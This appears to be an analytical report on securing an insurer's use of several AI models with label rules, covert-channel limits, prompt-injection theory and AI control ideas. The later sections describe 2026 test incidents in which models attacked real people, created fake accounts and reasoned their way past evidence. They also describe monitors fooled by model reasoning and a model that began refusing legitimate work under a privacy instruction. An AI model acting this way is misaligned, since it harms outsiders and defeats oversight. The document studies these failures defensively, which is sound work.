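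A language model measured the leaks, so this was also a small trial of machine review. On 50 rewritten requests, the majority of human raters agreed with the model's verdict in 43 cases. In five of the other seven, the model flagged a leak that the raters didn't see. The remaining two were among the 25 requests the model marked as clean, and may have contained leaks it missed. That is too many possible misses for the insurer to let such a model approve medical releases alone.

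Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, don't rewrite the request. They split it into sentences, and a small neural network sends each one to either the local or the outside model. They trained the network with the reward

R = g − 5ℓ²

where g is 1 if the final answer is as good as the outside model's answer to the full request and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is the share of private details that leaked. Squaring ℓ makes large leaks especially costly. With an unsquared penalty, the quality of the answers was almost the same, but more than 80% of the private details leaked in 16.2% of the medical test cases, compared with 1.1% with the squared penalty. An average leak rate can therefore hide a number of disasters.

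On medical conversations with invented personal details, Privacy-R1 kept the quality for 89.5% of requests and leaked 5.1% of the details, compared with 82.0% and 9.2% for PAPILLON. But the details counted are things like names, dates and clinics, so a system could send every symptom to the outside model and still get a perfect privacy score. Symptoms are much of what the insurer's Medical category protects. Hui and colleagues seem to overstate the benefit on PAPILLON's own requests. Their scores for four local models working alone are identical to PAPILLON's scores with those models before its developers tuned its prompts. Privacy-R1's gain shrinks from 14.3 points to 4.6 when measured against the 81.5% that PAPILLON's developers report for the local model alone.

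In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) judge each detail by whether the outside model needs it, regardless of type. A peanut allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for a Python script. They trained a rewriter that received the lowest possible reward whenever it let an unneeded private detail through. Otherwise, its reward rose with the share of needed details it kept.

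The medical test uses exam questions with irrelevant private details added. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, the system got 66.7% right, compared with 60.7% for the local model alone and 79.5% for the outside model with the full question. It leaked at least one unneeded detail in 4.2% of cases, compared with 46.7% for PAPILLON. Presidio, a standard redaction tool, got 64.2% right and leaked unneeded details in 1.8% of cases, but on everyday requests it leaked them in 89.6% of cases.

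By this standard, telling A about the claimant's operation isn't a leak, because A needs to know about it. That need is a sensible reason to ask for a release, but it doesn't show that the release is acceptable. Huang and colleagues also found that 6.6% of their rewrites contained a sensitive detail that wasn't in the original. One added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child's heart. If D invented an earlier injury in the same way, A would reason correctly from a false medical history.

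All these systems trust the local model to decide what information leaves, so the local model is the declassifier. At the insurer, the declassifier would be D, the smallest of the four models.

### Harmless requests that identify someone together

A request without a name can still point to one person. The usual measure is *k-anonymity*, where k is the number of people in some population who match everything the request reveals. Suppose the insurer has 200,000 policyholders and sends A three requests about the same claimant:

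- The first mentions a woman in her fifties, which fits one policyholder in 10 and leaves k = 20,000.
- The second mentions a shoulder operation, which fits one in 100 and leaves k = 2,000.
- The third mentions a roofer, which fits one in 200 and leaves k = 1,000.

Each request looks safe on its own, but if the three facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit all three is about 200,000 / (10 × 100 × 200) = 1.

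Huang and colleagues had a language model check their own rewrites, and it found a risk of re-identification from combined clues in 39.6% of them. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), three of PAPILLON's developers, tried to reduce this risk by adding an estimate of k to the goals they used to tune PAPILLON's prompts. With one local model, the share of leaked private details fell from 29.1% to 11.0%, but with another it rose from 35.1% to 66.5%. The estimate of k hardly changed in most cases. A language model makes this estimate from its general knowledge of population statistics, which nobody has checked against real data.

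*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a register of 205,504 real emergency patients to count matching patients instead of estimating their number. In the simulation, a local model handles a hospital visit and consults three outside specialists, which are also language models. Before they answer, the specialists may ask for one more fact, which can be personal, such as the patient's employer. Another model then extracts every clue from the messages and counts the patients in the register who match. A patient is considered re-identifiable if ten or fewer people in the register match the clues.

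PrivMeSA trains the local model to answer correctly, keep invented personal details out of its messages, and keep k high. In the table, "plain delegation" means an untrained local model told to protect privacy. Accuracy is the average over three tasks, such as naming the diagnosis.

| Local model and system | Accuracy | Visits in which a personal detail leaked | Re-identifiable from one visit | Re-identifiable from all visits |
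|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, plain delegation | 56.4% | 94.3% | 48% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B, PAPILLON | 52.6% | 21.2% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, PrivMeSA | 59.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite 4.2 8B, plain delegation | 42.5% | 98.0% | 74% | 99% |
| Granite 4.2 8B, PAPILLON | 42.0% | 79.9% | 42% | 91% |
| Granite 4.2 8B, PrivMeSA | 58.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

PAPILLON's results depend heavily on the local model. With the weaker one, it failed to protect most patients, which is a bad sign for an insurer that would rely on D. The comparison favours PrivMeSA somewhat, because its developers trained it on 1,700 patients from the same hospital data and used PAPILLON's prompts as published.

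The local model's training has to include specialists that ask personal questions. When Wang and colleagues trained the model with specialists that never did and then tested it with ones that did, it gave away a personal detail in 80.8% of visits. Its answers were almost as accurate as before, so testing accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The main results show no re-identifications among 100 patients, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The risk also depends on the size of the register. Even with all visits linked, the median patient still matched 3,588 people, or 1.7% of the register. The same clues would narrow an insurer's 20,000 policyholders to only about 350, and A's vendor knows which insurer sent the request.

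One of the comparisons suggests that the insurer could train D instead of sending data out. With similar training but no outside specialists, the local Gemma model reached 56.2% accuracy. Consulting specialists added three points on average, but 7.5 points for diagnosis. The insurer should therefore find out how much training improves D before it sends medical data out.

The vendor can combine clues only if it notices that several requests belong together. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by hiding the users' identities in real conversations and matching each conversation to earlier ones with similar content. The method correctly identified at least one conversation for about 50–75% of roughly 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of users in a much larger set of general chats. At the setting that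 gave these results, it also wrongly matched 10% of outsiders to a known user. Rewriting the text before sending it made almost no difference.

Pham and colleagues tried to identify the author of a request, whereas the insurer is worried about the person the request describes. But requests about one unusual claim probably resemble each other at least as much as one person's chats do, so the insurer should assume that the vendor can link them. It should calculate k from everything it has ever sent the vendor about a claimant.

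A model may also make the connection without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Claude 4.5 linked scattered clues to an identity in 70–80% of routine analyses in which nobody had asked it to identify anyone. If A did this, its answer would contain a claimant's name next to a diagnosis and still carry the label Internal. In a harder test, where the user asked for a specific person's identity, an instruction to protect privacy nearly eliminated these links for both Claude 4.5 and GPT-5. The instruction made GPT-5 only slightly less useful, but Claude 4.5 began to refuse legitimate work.

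### How much 1,000 answers can reveal

So far the local model has been honest, if sometimes careless. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's possibly dishonest program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that blocking the program's files and messages isn't enough. The program could still leak information through a legitimate bill whose amount depends on the data, or through a covert channel, such as slowing the computer down in a way that others can observe.

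When such channels cannot be eliminated, the fallback is to limit how much they can carry. The Orange Book classed a covert channel's rate as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, and it called for systems to be able to log the use of any channel that could exceed one bit in ten seconds. Even one bit per second adds up to 10,800 bytes a day, or about five pages of text.

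The same arithmetic applies to answers that the insurer releases on purpose. Suppose B answers one question about each of 1,000 Confidential contracts, and the insurer declassifies the answers to Internal. In the worst case, B chooses its answers to encode other information.

A series of 1,000 yes-or-no answers can carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. That is slightly less than one text message can hold, but enough for 33 nine-digit account numbers.

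**Free text.** Suppose each answer has 200 words, or about 1,200 characters. If each character can be any of the 95 printable ones, an answer carries up to 1,200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 7,900 bits, and 1,000 answers carry up to 7.9 million bits, or about one megabyte. The limit is much lower if the answers have to read like normal English. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per character, which gives about 1.2 million bits for 1,000 answers, still 1,200 times as much as the yes-or-no answers.

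If B gives these answers over an eight-hour day, the yes-or-no answers carry 0.03 bits per second, which is below even the Orange Book's threshold for logging. The free text carries between 42 and 270 bits per second.

The 1,000-bit limit holds only if observers see nothing except the answers. If they could also distinguish eight response times, each answer would carry three more bits, raising the total to 4,000. The insurer can prevent this by releasing the answers in a fixed order and at fixed times. It should also count "no answer" as a third option, which raises the limit to 1,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,585 bits.

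However, a limit on capacity works well against the theft of long documents but badly against the theft of short facts, because the number of bits leaked doesn't measure the harm done. If the 1,000 files were medical, 1,000 bits would be exactly enough to reveal which of 1,000 claimants have HIV.

### Why noninterference is too strict for useful agents

Noninterference requires that secrets have no effect on what outsiders see, which would avoid this counting. It is the property behind LLMbda's main theorem. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that a useful agent can't meet this requirement. For example, Alice's assistant answers any meeting request by sending her calendar. Outsiders then see a reply that depends on private data, so the assistant's intended behavior violates noninterference.

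Robust declassification also rules out this assistant, because a stranger's email determines whether the calendar is sent. Alice would have to endorse the check that the email is a meeting request. An ordinary release policy could allow the reply, but someone has to write one for every task.

Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary *reference agent* that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell two possible secrets apart, the attacker could also do so with the reference agent, perhaps by sending it a different email.

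Suppose an attacker's email says "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys. This counts as secure, since the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting instead. If the email also gets the assistant to include a password reset code, the assistant doesn't count as secure, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

The main theorem concerns a *fence*, a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. With a fence, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the agent's messages but not their timing. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call and that when the model obeys is fixed in advance. If the monitor withdraws the tools only after the agent has read the email, even if the agent hasn't yet read the secret, an instruction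 can still leak what was already in memory. The insurer's second run of D fits the fence pattern because it has no connection to A when it opens the claimant's account.

Dongol also compares approving the use of a tool with approving an exact message. If Alice approves the use of the mail tool, an injected message can use up her approval before the planned one is sent. If she approves the exact text, no other text can be sent, but an attacker who can see when the message goes out may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

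Another theorem makes the declassifier's job easier. If the reference agent reveals at most certain facts, a relatively secure agent reveals at most the same facts. The head of medical claims can therefore check that the plan sends A only the four approved fields, without imagining every possible injection.

Relative security compares which secrets an attacker can distinguish, not how much the attacker learns. Suppose an agent is meant to let outsiders guess a four-digit PIN and tell them whether the guess is right, but an injection makes it send the PIN itself. Relative security counts this as secure, because for any two PINs there is a guess that would tell them apart, even though the reply to one guess reveals at most one bit and the PIN contains about 13.3. Dongol defines a stricter version, *uniform* relative security, which rules out this case by requiring that the reference agent's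 inputs not depend on the secret.

Dongol checked the proofs by computer, along with the verdicts on 25 small example agents. The proofs don't cover a model that reads a secret before it decides whether to obey, as a backdoored B might. The insurer therefore still has to limit how many of B's answers it releases and how much information each one can carry.

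## How label rules compare with AI control proposals

Like label rules, *AI control* proposals are meant to limit the harm from models that nobody can vouch for. The deployer pairs a stronger model that it doesn't judge safe with a weaker one that it does, and uses the weaker model and people to limit the harm the stronger one can do. Both approaches call some components "trusted", but the word means something different in each.

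### Two meanings of "trusted"

The security term describes a component's job, which is to uphold the policy. In AI control, a trusted model is one that the deployer judges unlikely to work against it, so the term expresses an opinion about the model. At the insurer, the two often come apart:

| Component and task | Does the policy rely on it? | Is it unlikely to work against the insurer? |
|---|---|---|
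| Label-checking software | Yes | It has no aims of its own |
| D drafting a reply to a claimant's email | No, because the draft is Low | Probably |
| D deciding what to send to A | Yes | Probably |
| B reading a Confidential contract | No, because the servers are isolated | Uncertain |
| A writing letter templates that nobody checks | Yes | Uncertain |

The last row is the worrying one because the insurer relies on A without being sure about it. A model trusted in the control sense can still deserve a Low integrity label. For example, D may have no tendency to cheat but follow every instruction that someone plants in an email.

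In both schemes, the most able model may end up the least trusted. A control proposal can treat a weak model as safe partly because it couldn't plan sabotage and hide it, an argument that weakens as models improve. Good behaviour doesn't fully make up for this, because a very able model may misbehave less often than its predecessors and still do more damage when it does. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

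Label rules and control proposals lead to similar rankings for secrecy, although label rules don't measure ability. Makers of the most capable models often keep the weights private, which is why A's secrecy label is lower than D's. If A's maker let the insurer install A on its own isolated servers, A's secrecy label could rise. Under a control proposal, the insurer would trust A no more than before, since A would be just as capable of working against it there. The insurer would also question A's High integrity label, which rests partly on the maker's reputation.

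### Four ways a model could do harm

| Case | What the rules block | What they only confine | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model tries to send out a secret file | Sending it to anyone who may not read it | Leaks through answers that the insurer releases | Permitted readers who pass it on |
| A model follows instructions planted in a web page | Changes to High objects and leaks of secret data | False or useless Low answers | Harm to outsiders that needs no secret data |
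| A model hands over subtly bad work that its permissions allow | Nothing | Bad work by a Low model | Bad work by a High model |
| The checking model shares its origin with the model it checks | Approval by a Low model | What a single false approval can change | Two High models with the same flaw |

**The secret file.** Suppose B has read the Confidential reinsurance prices and tries to email them to a competitor. The software refuses the email because it would be a write from Confidential to Public. Nobody has to notice that the email is suspicious or work out why B wrote it, so watching B's behaviour adds less here than in the other three cases. B could still leak a limited amount through answers that the insurer declassifies.

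**The web page.** Suppose A looks up repair costs on a public web page and follows instructions hidden there. Reading the page makes A's run Low, so it can't change the letter templates. If its context contains Internal data, it can't publish that data either. But a run that has read only public pages may write to anything that is Public and Low, including most of the internet. It could open accounts, pester strangers or attack another company's website without breaking a label rule.

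The rules protect only objects that have labels, and the insurer has no labels for other people's computers. It can close this gap with an ordinary permission list that names the few outside addresses each model may write to. Outsiders with their own label rules would also have some protection, because anything A sent them would arrive labeled Low.

Suppose A writes a template for claim rejection letters that gives customers 14 days to appeal, when the policy terms give them 30. The label rules allow this because A may write templates, the template has the right label, and no rule covers the number of days. If B had written the template, the draft would have been labeled Low and couldn't have replaced the real template without an endorsement. Because A is High, the mistake goes straight into the letters.

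In this case somebody has to judge the work itself, which is the kind of checking that control proposals address. Labels can still help narrow down what to check, because the work that most needs checking is whatever High models write to High objects. The secrecy labels also determine who may check it. For example, D may read the template, but C may not.

### When the checker and the author share an origin

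The insurer might have a second run of A check the template. Both runs are High, so the check satisfies the rules. But whatever made the first run write 14 days may also make the second run approve it.

Businesses faced this problem long before they had computers. In 1987, the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson compared commercial and military security and argued that companies worry more about fraud and error than about disclosure. They wrote that "a lattice model is not sufficient" for integrity policies of this kind, and Nash and Poland quote the remark in a paper on commercial security.

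Clark and Wilson's own model has two main principles. The first is that staff may change important data only through approved programs that keep it consistent. The second, called *separation of duty*, is that no one person may carry out every step of a transaction. In a purchase, for example, different people place the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Someone who could do all four could pay a friend's company for goods that never arrived, but four different people would have to collude to do so.

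Two runs of A are like one clerk with two logins, and so are B and C, although their secrecy labels make them look different.

An obvious fix is to record origin as a category, like Medical. Let O(m) be the set of model m's origins, such as its base model and any model whose answers helped to train it. A check should count only if

O(checker) ∩ O(author) = ∅

Ordinary categories work the other way round, because they admit a reader who has *all* of an object's categories, not one who has none of them. There is a way to get the same effect. If U is the set of all origins, the insurer can give each model a category for every origin it *doesn't* have, and mark each text with its author's origins. The usual rule then admits a reader exactly when

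U ∖ O(reader) ⊇ O(author)

which is the same condition. With these categories, D could read B's drafts and C couldn't.

This works in theory, but it would stop C from reading B's text for any purpose, even to translate it, and stop B from rereading its own draft. A text that passed through several models would accumulate all their origins until no model could read it, a new form of label creep.

Separation of duty also depends on history. D may check B's work today and B may check D's tomorrow, but the insurer wants to prevent models of the same origin from doing two steps of the same payment. Nash and Poland give an example of such a *dynamic* policy from real commerce. They found that mechanisms based on the Orange Book alone can't implement it, although other software can do so efficiently.

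I don't think origin should be a category. The insurer can keep it in the authorship record that stays with each text, and the router can compare the text's origins with the checker's when it picks one. Shared origin also comes in degrees. Two models with the same weights shouldn't count as separate checkers, and neither should a model and its student, because traits can pass between them through training data. A shared developer is weaker grounds for suspicion.

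### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, models under test attacked real people and companies. Both the barriers around the models and the models' own conduct affected what happened, so these incidents are useful for comparing the two approaches.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. In each, a different Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

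The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. In the most serious, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In this report's terms, the code arrived as Low and the maintainer declined to endorse it.

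Separation failed in a different way in each case. Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet connection but had one, so the network set-up that Anthropic trusted was not trustworthy. AISI had no barrier in place because it had deliberately given its agents internet access, which it no longer does as standard practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

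Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had no network restrictions. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Anthropic also believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened with proper isolation.

But models with the same access behaved very differently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's October 2026 report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and Opus 5 in 1%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. An open connection made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why the rates differed.

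The low figures may understate the risk. The newer Claude models often recognised that their alignment was being tested, and they may behave worse when they don't. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, not because it judged the attack harmful. And when Anthropic simulated its own PyPI incident, Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with AISI's figure of 1%. The two tests used different scenarios and measures, but an insurer that had seen only AISI's result would have thought much better of the model.

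Part of Mythos 5's conduct may result from a training decision that no customer could see. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when a task was impossible, and a second version without them. Employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

### Telling the model that its target is real

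During AISI's incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They took the summary it was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued the task with simulated tools, 25 times for each number of additions tested.

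The attack rate didn't fall. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 edits. But with about four or more edits, it usually said, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm.

A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

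Missing information therefore doesn't explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all supported the answer that let the attack continue. For instance, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was fake, though many real programmers keep such files. It also cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, though the year was 2026.

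Other results are less worrying. In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 stopped when it received unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The replays were simulations, so a model that suspected it was in one would have been right. AISI's team doesn't think this undermines its main findings about Mythos 5.

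The gap between a model's answers and its actions is a reason for the insurer not to rely on labels that exist only in the prompt. B may disregard a line telling it that a file is confidential, so the label has to be in software that blocks the write. The gap also affects how the insurer collects evidence for integrity labels. If it had asked Mythos 5 whether attacking a stranger's project was acceptable, the model would often have given a reassuring answer. Only long, difficult tasks with a tempting shortcut would have revealed the problem.

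### A monitor that accepted the excuse

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review records of what a model did, including its written reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

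The monitor and the model it checked are both Claude models, but a shared developer alone doesn't explain the monitor's failure, because the same monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during that model's attack. Anthropic attributes the failure to the reasoning. Testing whether shared origin contributed would require comparing this monitor with an equally capable one from another developer.

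The low-water mark is a simpler account, since a checker that reads a Low model's explanation gives a Low verdict. But hiding the explanation isn't always better. In the incident with an internal research model, the monitor flagged the harm only because the model had noticed it and written about it, and flagged nothing when that reasoning was removed. The insurer could have D review B's work twice, once with B's explanation and once without, and send the work to a person if the reviews disagree.

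### How much of the danger the rules cover

There is a good case for building behavioural checks on top of label rules. Isolation would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, whatever the models were thinking. Behavioural checks were much less consistent. In Anthropic's tests, a filter that its coding product uses to block dangerous actions would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Behavioural checks also need some separation to work at all, because a model that can edit its own logs or bypass the reviewer can defeat even a very good check.

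The opposing view is that labels address the lesser part of the danger. They are best at stopping a model from reading or changing things it shouldn't have access to, but most of the work a deployer wants from a capable model is work it has permission to do. A model that worked against its deployer could do so within those permissions, like A with its 14 days. The basic label rules also don't protect outsiders, who were the victims in the 2026 incidents. And the scheme assumes that no model can break the software that enforces it, an assumption that OpenAI's models have made harder to rely on.

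I think both views are right, but about different models. The rules stop nearly everything harmful that B could do, because its output is Low and its servers are isolated. D may read every file and write to the ledger, so the rules stop very little of what it could do wrong. The more the insurer relies on a model, the less the rules protect it from that model. The insurer should therefore direct most of its behavioural checks at the templates A writes and the payouts D approves, even though B is the model its staff are most likely to worry about.

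## What separation costs and how to check that it works

The insurer can enforce its labels by running one shared system, where software checks the labels on every access, or by giving each level its own models and servers and connecting them only through guards. Governments spent decades trying to build shared systems and mostly ended up with separate ones.

### Sharing a system or splitting it

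Military computing produced four arrangements, and each has an equivalent for AI models:

| Arrangement | How it works | Equivalent at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| System high | All users have clearance for everything on the computer, and whatever leaves it counts as top-level until someone reviews it | D does all its work at Confidential + Medical, even questions about opening hours |
| Multiple single-level machines | Each level has its own computers and network | Each label has its own server and its own copy of D |
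| Separation kernel | A small, carefully checked program divides one computer into sealed compartments, each at one level | Several copies of D share a server but not its memory |
| Full multilevel security | One system holds every level and compares labels on each access | One copy of D serves every level, and software labels each run |

The US Department of Defense spent several billion dollars on research into full multilevel security from about 1980 to 2005, according to *Multilevel security*. Yet most government systems now run system high, with a separate network for each level. The multilevel products still in use are mostly guards between those networks.

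Neumann (2024), in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*, collects explanations from people who built such systems. One of them, Steve Lipner, led the development of VAX SVS at the computer maker Digital Equipment. He cancelled the project when it was most of the way to class A1 because too few customers wanted it. A major aim of sharing a computer had been to spare each user from needing several, but computers became cheap and multilevel systems stayed awkward to use. For example, someone who reads a Secret message and wants to send an unclassified reply has to declassify the reply first. Developers can exempt the mail program from the "no write down" rule, but the program then becomes trusted code, and after enough exemptions there is too much trusted code to verify.

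Steven Bellovin, another contributor, tried to protect sensitive data at AT&T with a multilevel system and gave up. The system needed guards in many places, and so many people would have had to write them that no one could have been sure they were all correct.

A British project failed more expensively. Between 1989 and 1999, the Royal Air Force spent £500 million on a stores system for 80 bases, with a one-way link between separate databases for things like jet fuel and nuclear bombs. After the Cold War, classification rules eased, and almost all the remaining Secret data turned out to be manuals that never changed. The air force put them on a CD and locked it in a safe. The insurer should likewise check how many of its medical files any model needs, because closed claims can stay offline.

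The original argument for sharing hardware applies again to large models, because the servers they need are expensive. Suppose a server for B costs €300,000 and is busy 20% of the time. Separate servers for Public, Internal and Confidential work would cost €900,000 and be idle 93% of the time on average. The insurer could instead use one server for one level at a time and clear its memory before switching levels. Government offices tried this with whole computers and found it very inconvenient, but it could work for summaries produced overnight.

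Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions recommends one search index with strict filters over a separate store for each level, because separate stores can lose context (Collins, 2026, *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*). But if the filters fail, a model can retrieve a document that its user has no clearance to read.

Neumann thinks multilevel systems are unlikely to become common but could be realistic in tightly constrained settings. An insurer with four models and five labels may be such a setting. I think the insurer should put only the medical work on separate servers, with its own copy of D, and use label-checking software for everything else. D is small, so a second copy is cheap. B would then have no connection to the medical files, and a bug in the label checks couldn't create one.

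With this split, each side needs its own spare server, because the ordinary copy of D can't take over medical work. The ordinary side also works from incomplete records. Military databases have the same problem when a ship carries secret missiles and a clerk without clearance tries to book cargo on it. American systems show the clerk a cover story, such as a cargo of engine spares, while British ones show "classified". If the field for a claimant's illness is blank, A may write a tactless letter. If the field is marked "restricted", A's vendor learns that there is something to hide.

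Third, the insurer has to assess the whole route between the two sides, not just each guard. Under the Orange Book's companion rules, one class B3 system could generally handle data from Unclassified to Secret, and another could handle data from Confidential to Top Secret, but no system could hold both Unclassified and Top Secret data. Connecting the two systems at Secret broke that limit, although each was acceptable alone. Similarly, if one guard passes data from medical files to Internal and another passes data from Internal to the public website, together they create a route from the medical files to the website.

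### Three old failures and their counterparts

| Failure in government systems | Counterpart with AI models | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive classification | Harmless data gets a strict label, so the best model can't use it | Inferred |
| Exemptions that become routine | Users permanently allow whole classes of action | Documented for coding agents |
| Users who work around the rules | Staff paste work into private AI accounts | Inferred, though the motive is documented |

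**Excessive classification** comes partly from label creep, which raises labels even when nobody is overcautious. A 2004 review by JASON, a scientific advisory programme, also found that the people who produce information and the people who need it weigh the risks very differently. At the insurer, a clerk who marks a price list Confidential avoids blame for a leak, but a colleague gets a worse answer because A can't read the list. There are no field data on how often this happens with AI models, because Wang and colleagues found no system in use that let people label data by how much they trusted it. The insurer's rule that a detector may only make labels stricter will make the problem worse.

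**Exemptions** can weaken separation without breaking the rules. Dockmaster, a US government computer, held separate discussions about security products under evaluation. To save managers from logging in to each discussion separately, its operators created a category called "extend_high" that included all the others. Bell–LaPadula allows reading downwards, so this broke no rules, but anyone with the category could see everything. Neumann calls it "a terrible compromise".

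Coding agents show the same pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of its command-line coding tool had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule that allowed any command, explicitly or in effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Wang and colleagues found that such permissions tend only to grow, because no system they studied had a principled way to reduce them.

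People work around the approved system when it is too inconvenient. During the coronavirus crisis, the British cabinet met on Zoom, which was notoriously insecure, because ministers weren't allowed to take the government's encrypted terminals home. In the Afghan war, armed forces sent unencrypted signals to drones for fear that involving the National Security Agency would make the drones unusable.

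*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who pays for Claude privately and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official didn't admit to taking government data home, so the example shows only the temptation to do so.

### How the Pentagon uses AI at different levels

Official statements and press reports from 2026 describe separate services for separate levels. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the name the Pentagon now uses), announced that eight companies would provide AI for the department's networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers data up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) describes Level 7 as semi-official.

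GenAI.mil is a Pentagon platform for less sensitive work. Its version of ChatGPT is for controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). The platform had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Vincent adds that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces. None of these accounts explains in detail how the Pentagon keeps the services apart.

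By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to others, after a dispute over limits that Anthropic wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The insurer could lose a supplier through a contract dispute as well as a power cut, so its outage plans should cover both.

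The Air Force plans to push insights from the highest levels of intelligence down to troops in real time, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*. Under the "no write down" rule, sending each of these messages counts as declassifying it, and real-time delivery leaves little time for a person to read it first.

The Pentagon is also testing AI for assigning the labels. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that an Air Force system called ACME will begin a small trial within six months of an October memo. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. According to an official notice, the present process has high error rates and often over-classifies information,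 and there is a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

Josh Wallin, a defence researcher, told Lawrence that automation could reduce such mistakes but could also make them happen faster. It might also worsen the aggregation problem by speeding up declassification. In security terms, ACME would be a trusted component, since every later check relies on its labels. A planted sentence that caused it to assign a lower label would defeat all those checks.

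### What people do when a system keeps asking

In much of this scheme, a person gives the final approval for a release, an endorsement or a payment. Of the 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and a single programming task can trigger dozens of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

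Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't show how often users would refuse a dangerous one. To measure that, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

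Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human review to the automatic check would have raised that share to 89.6%.

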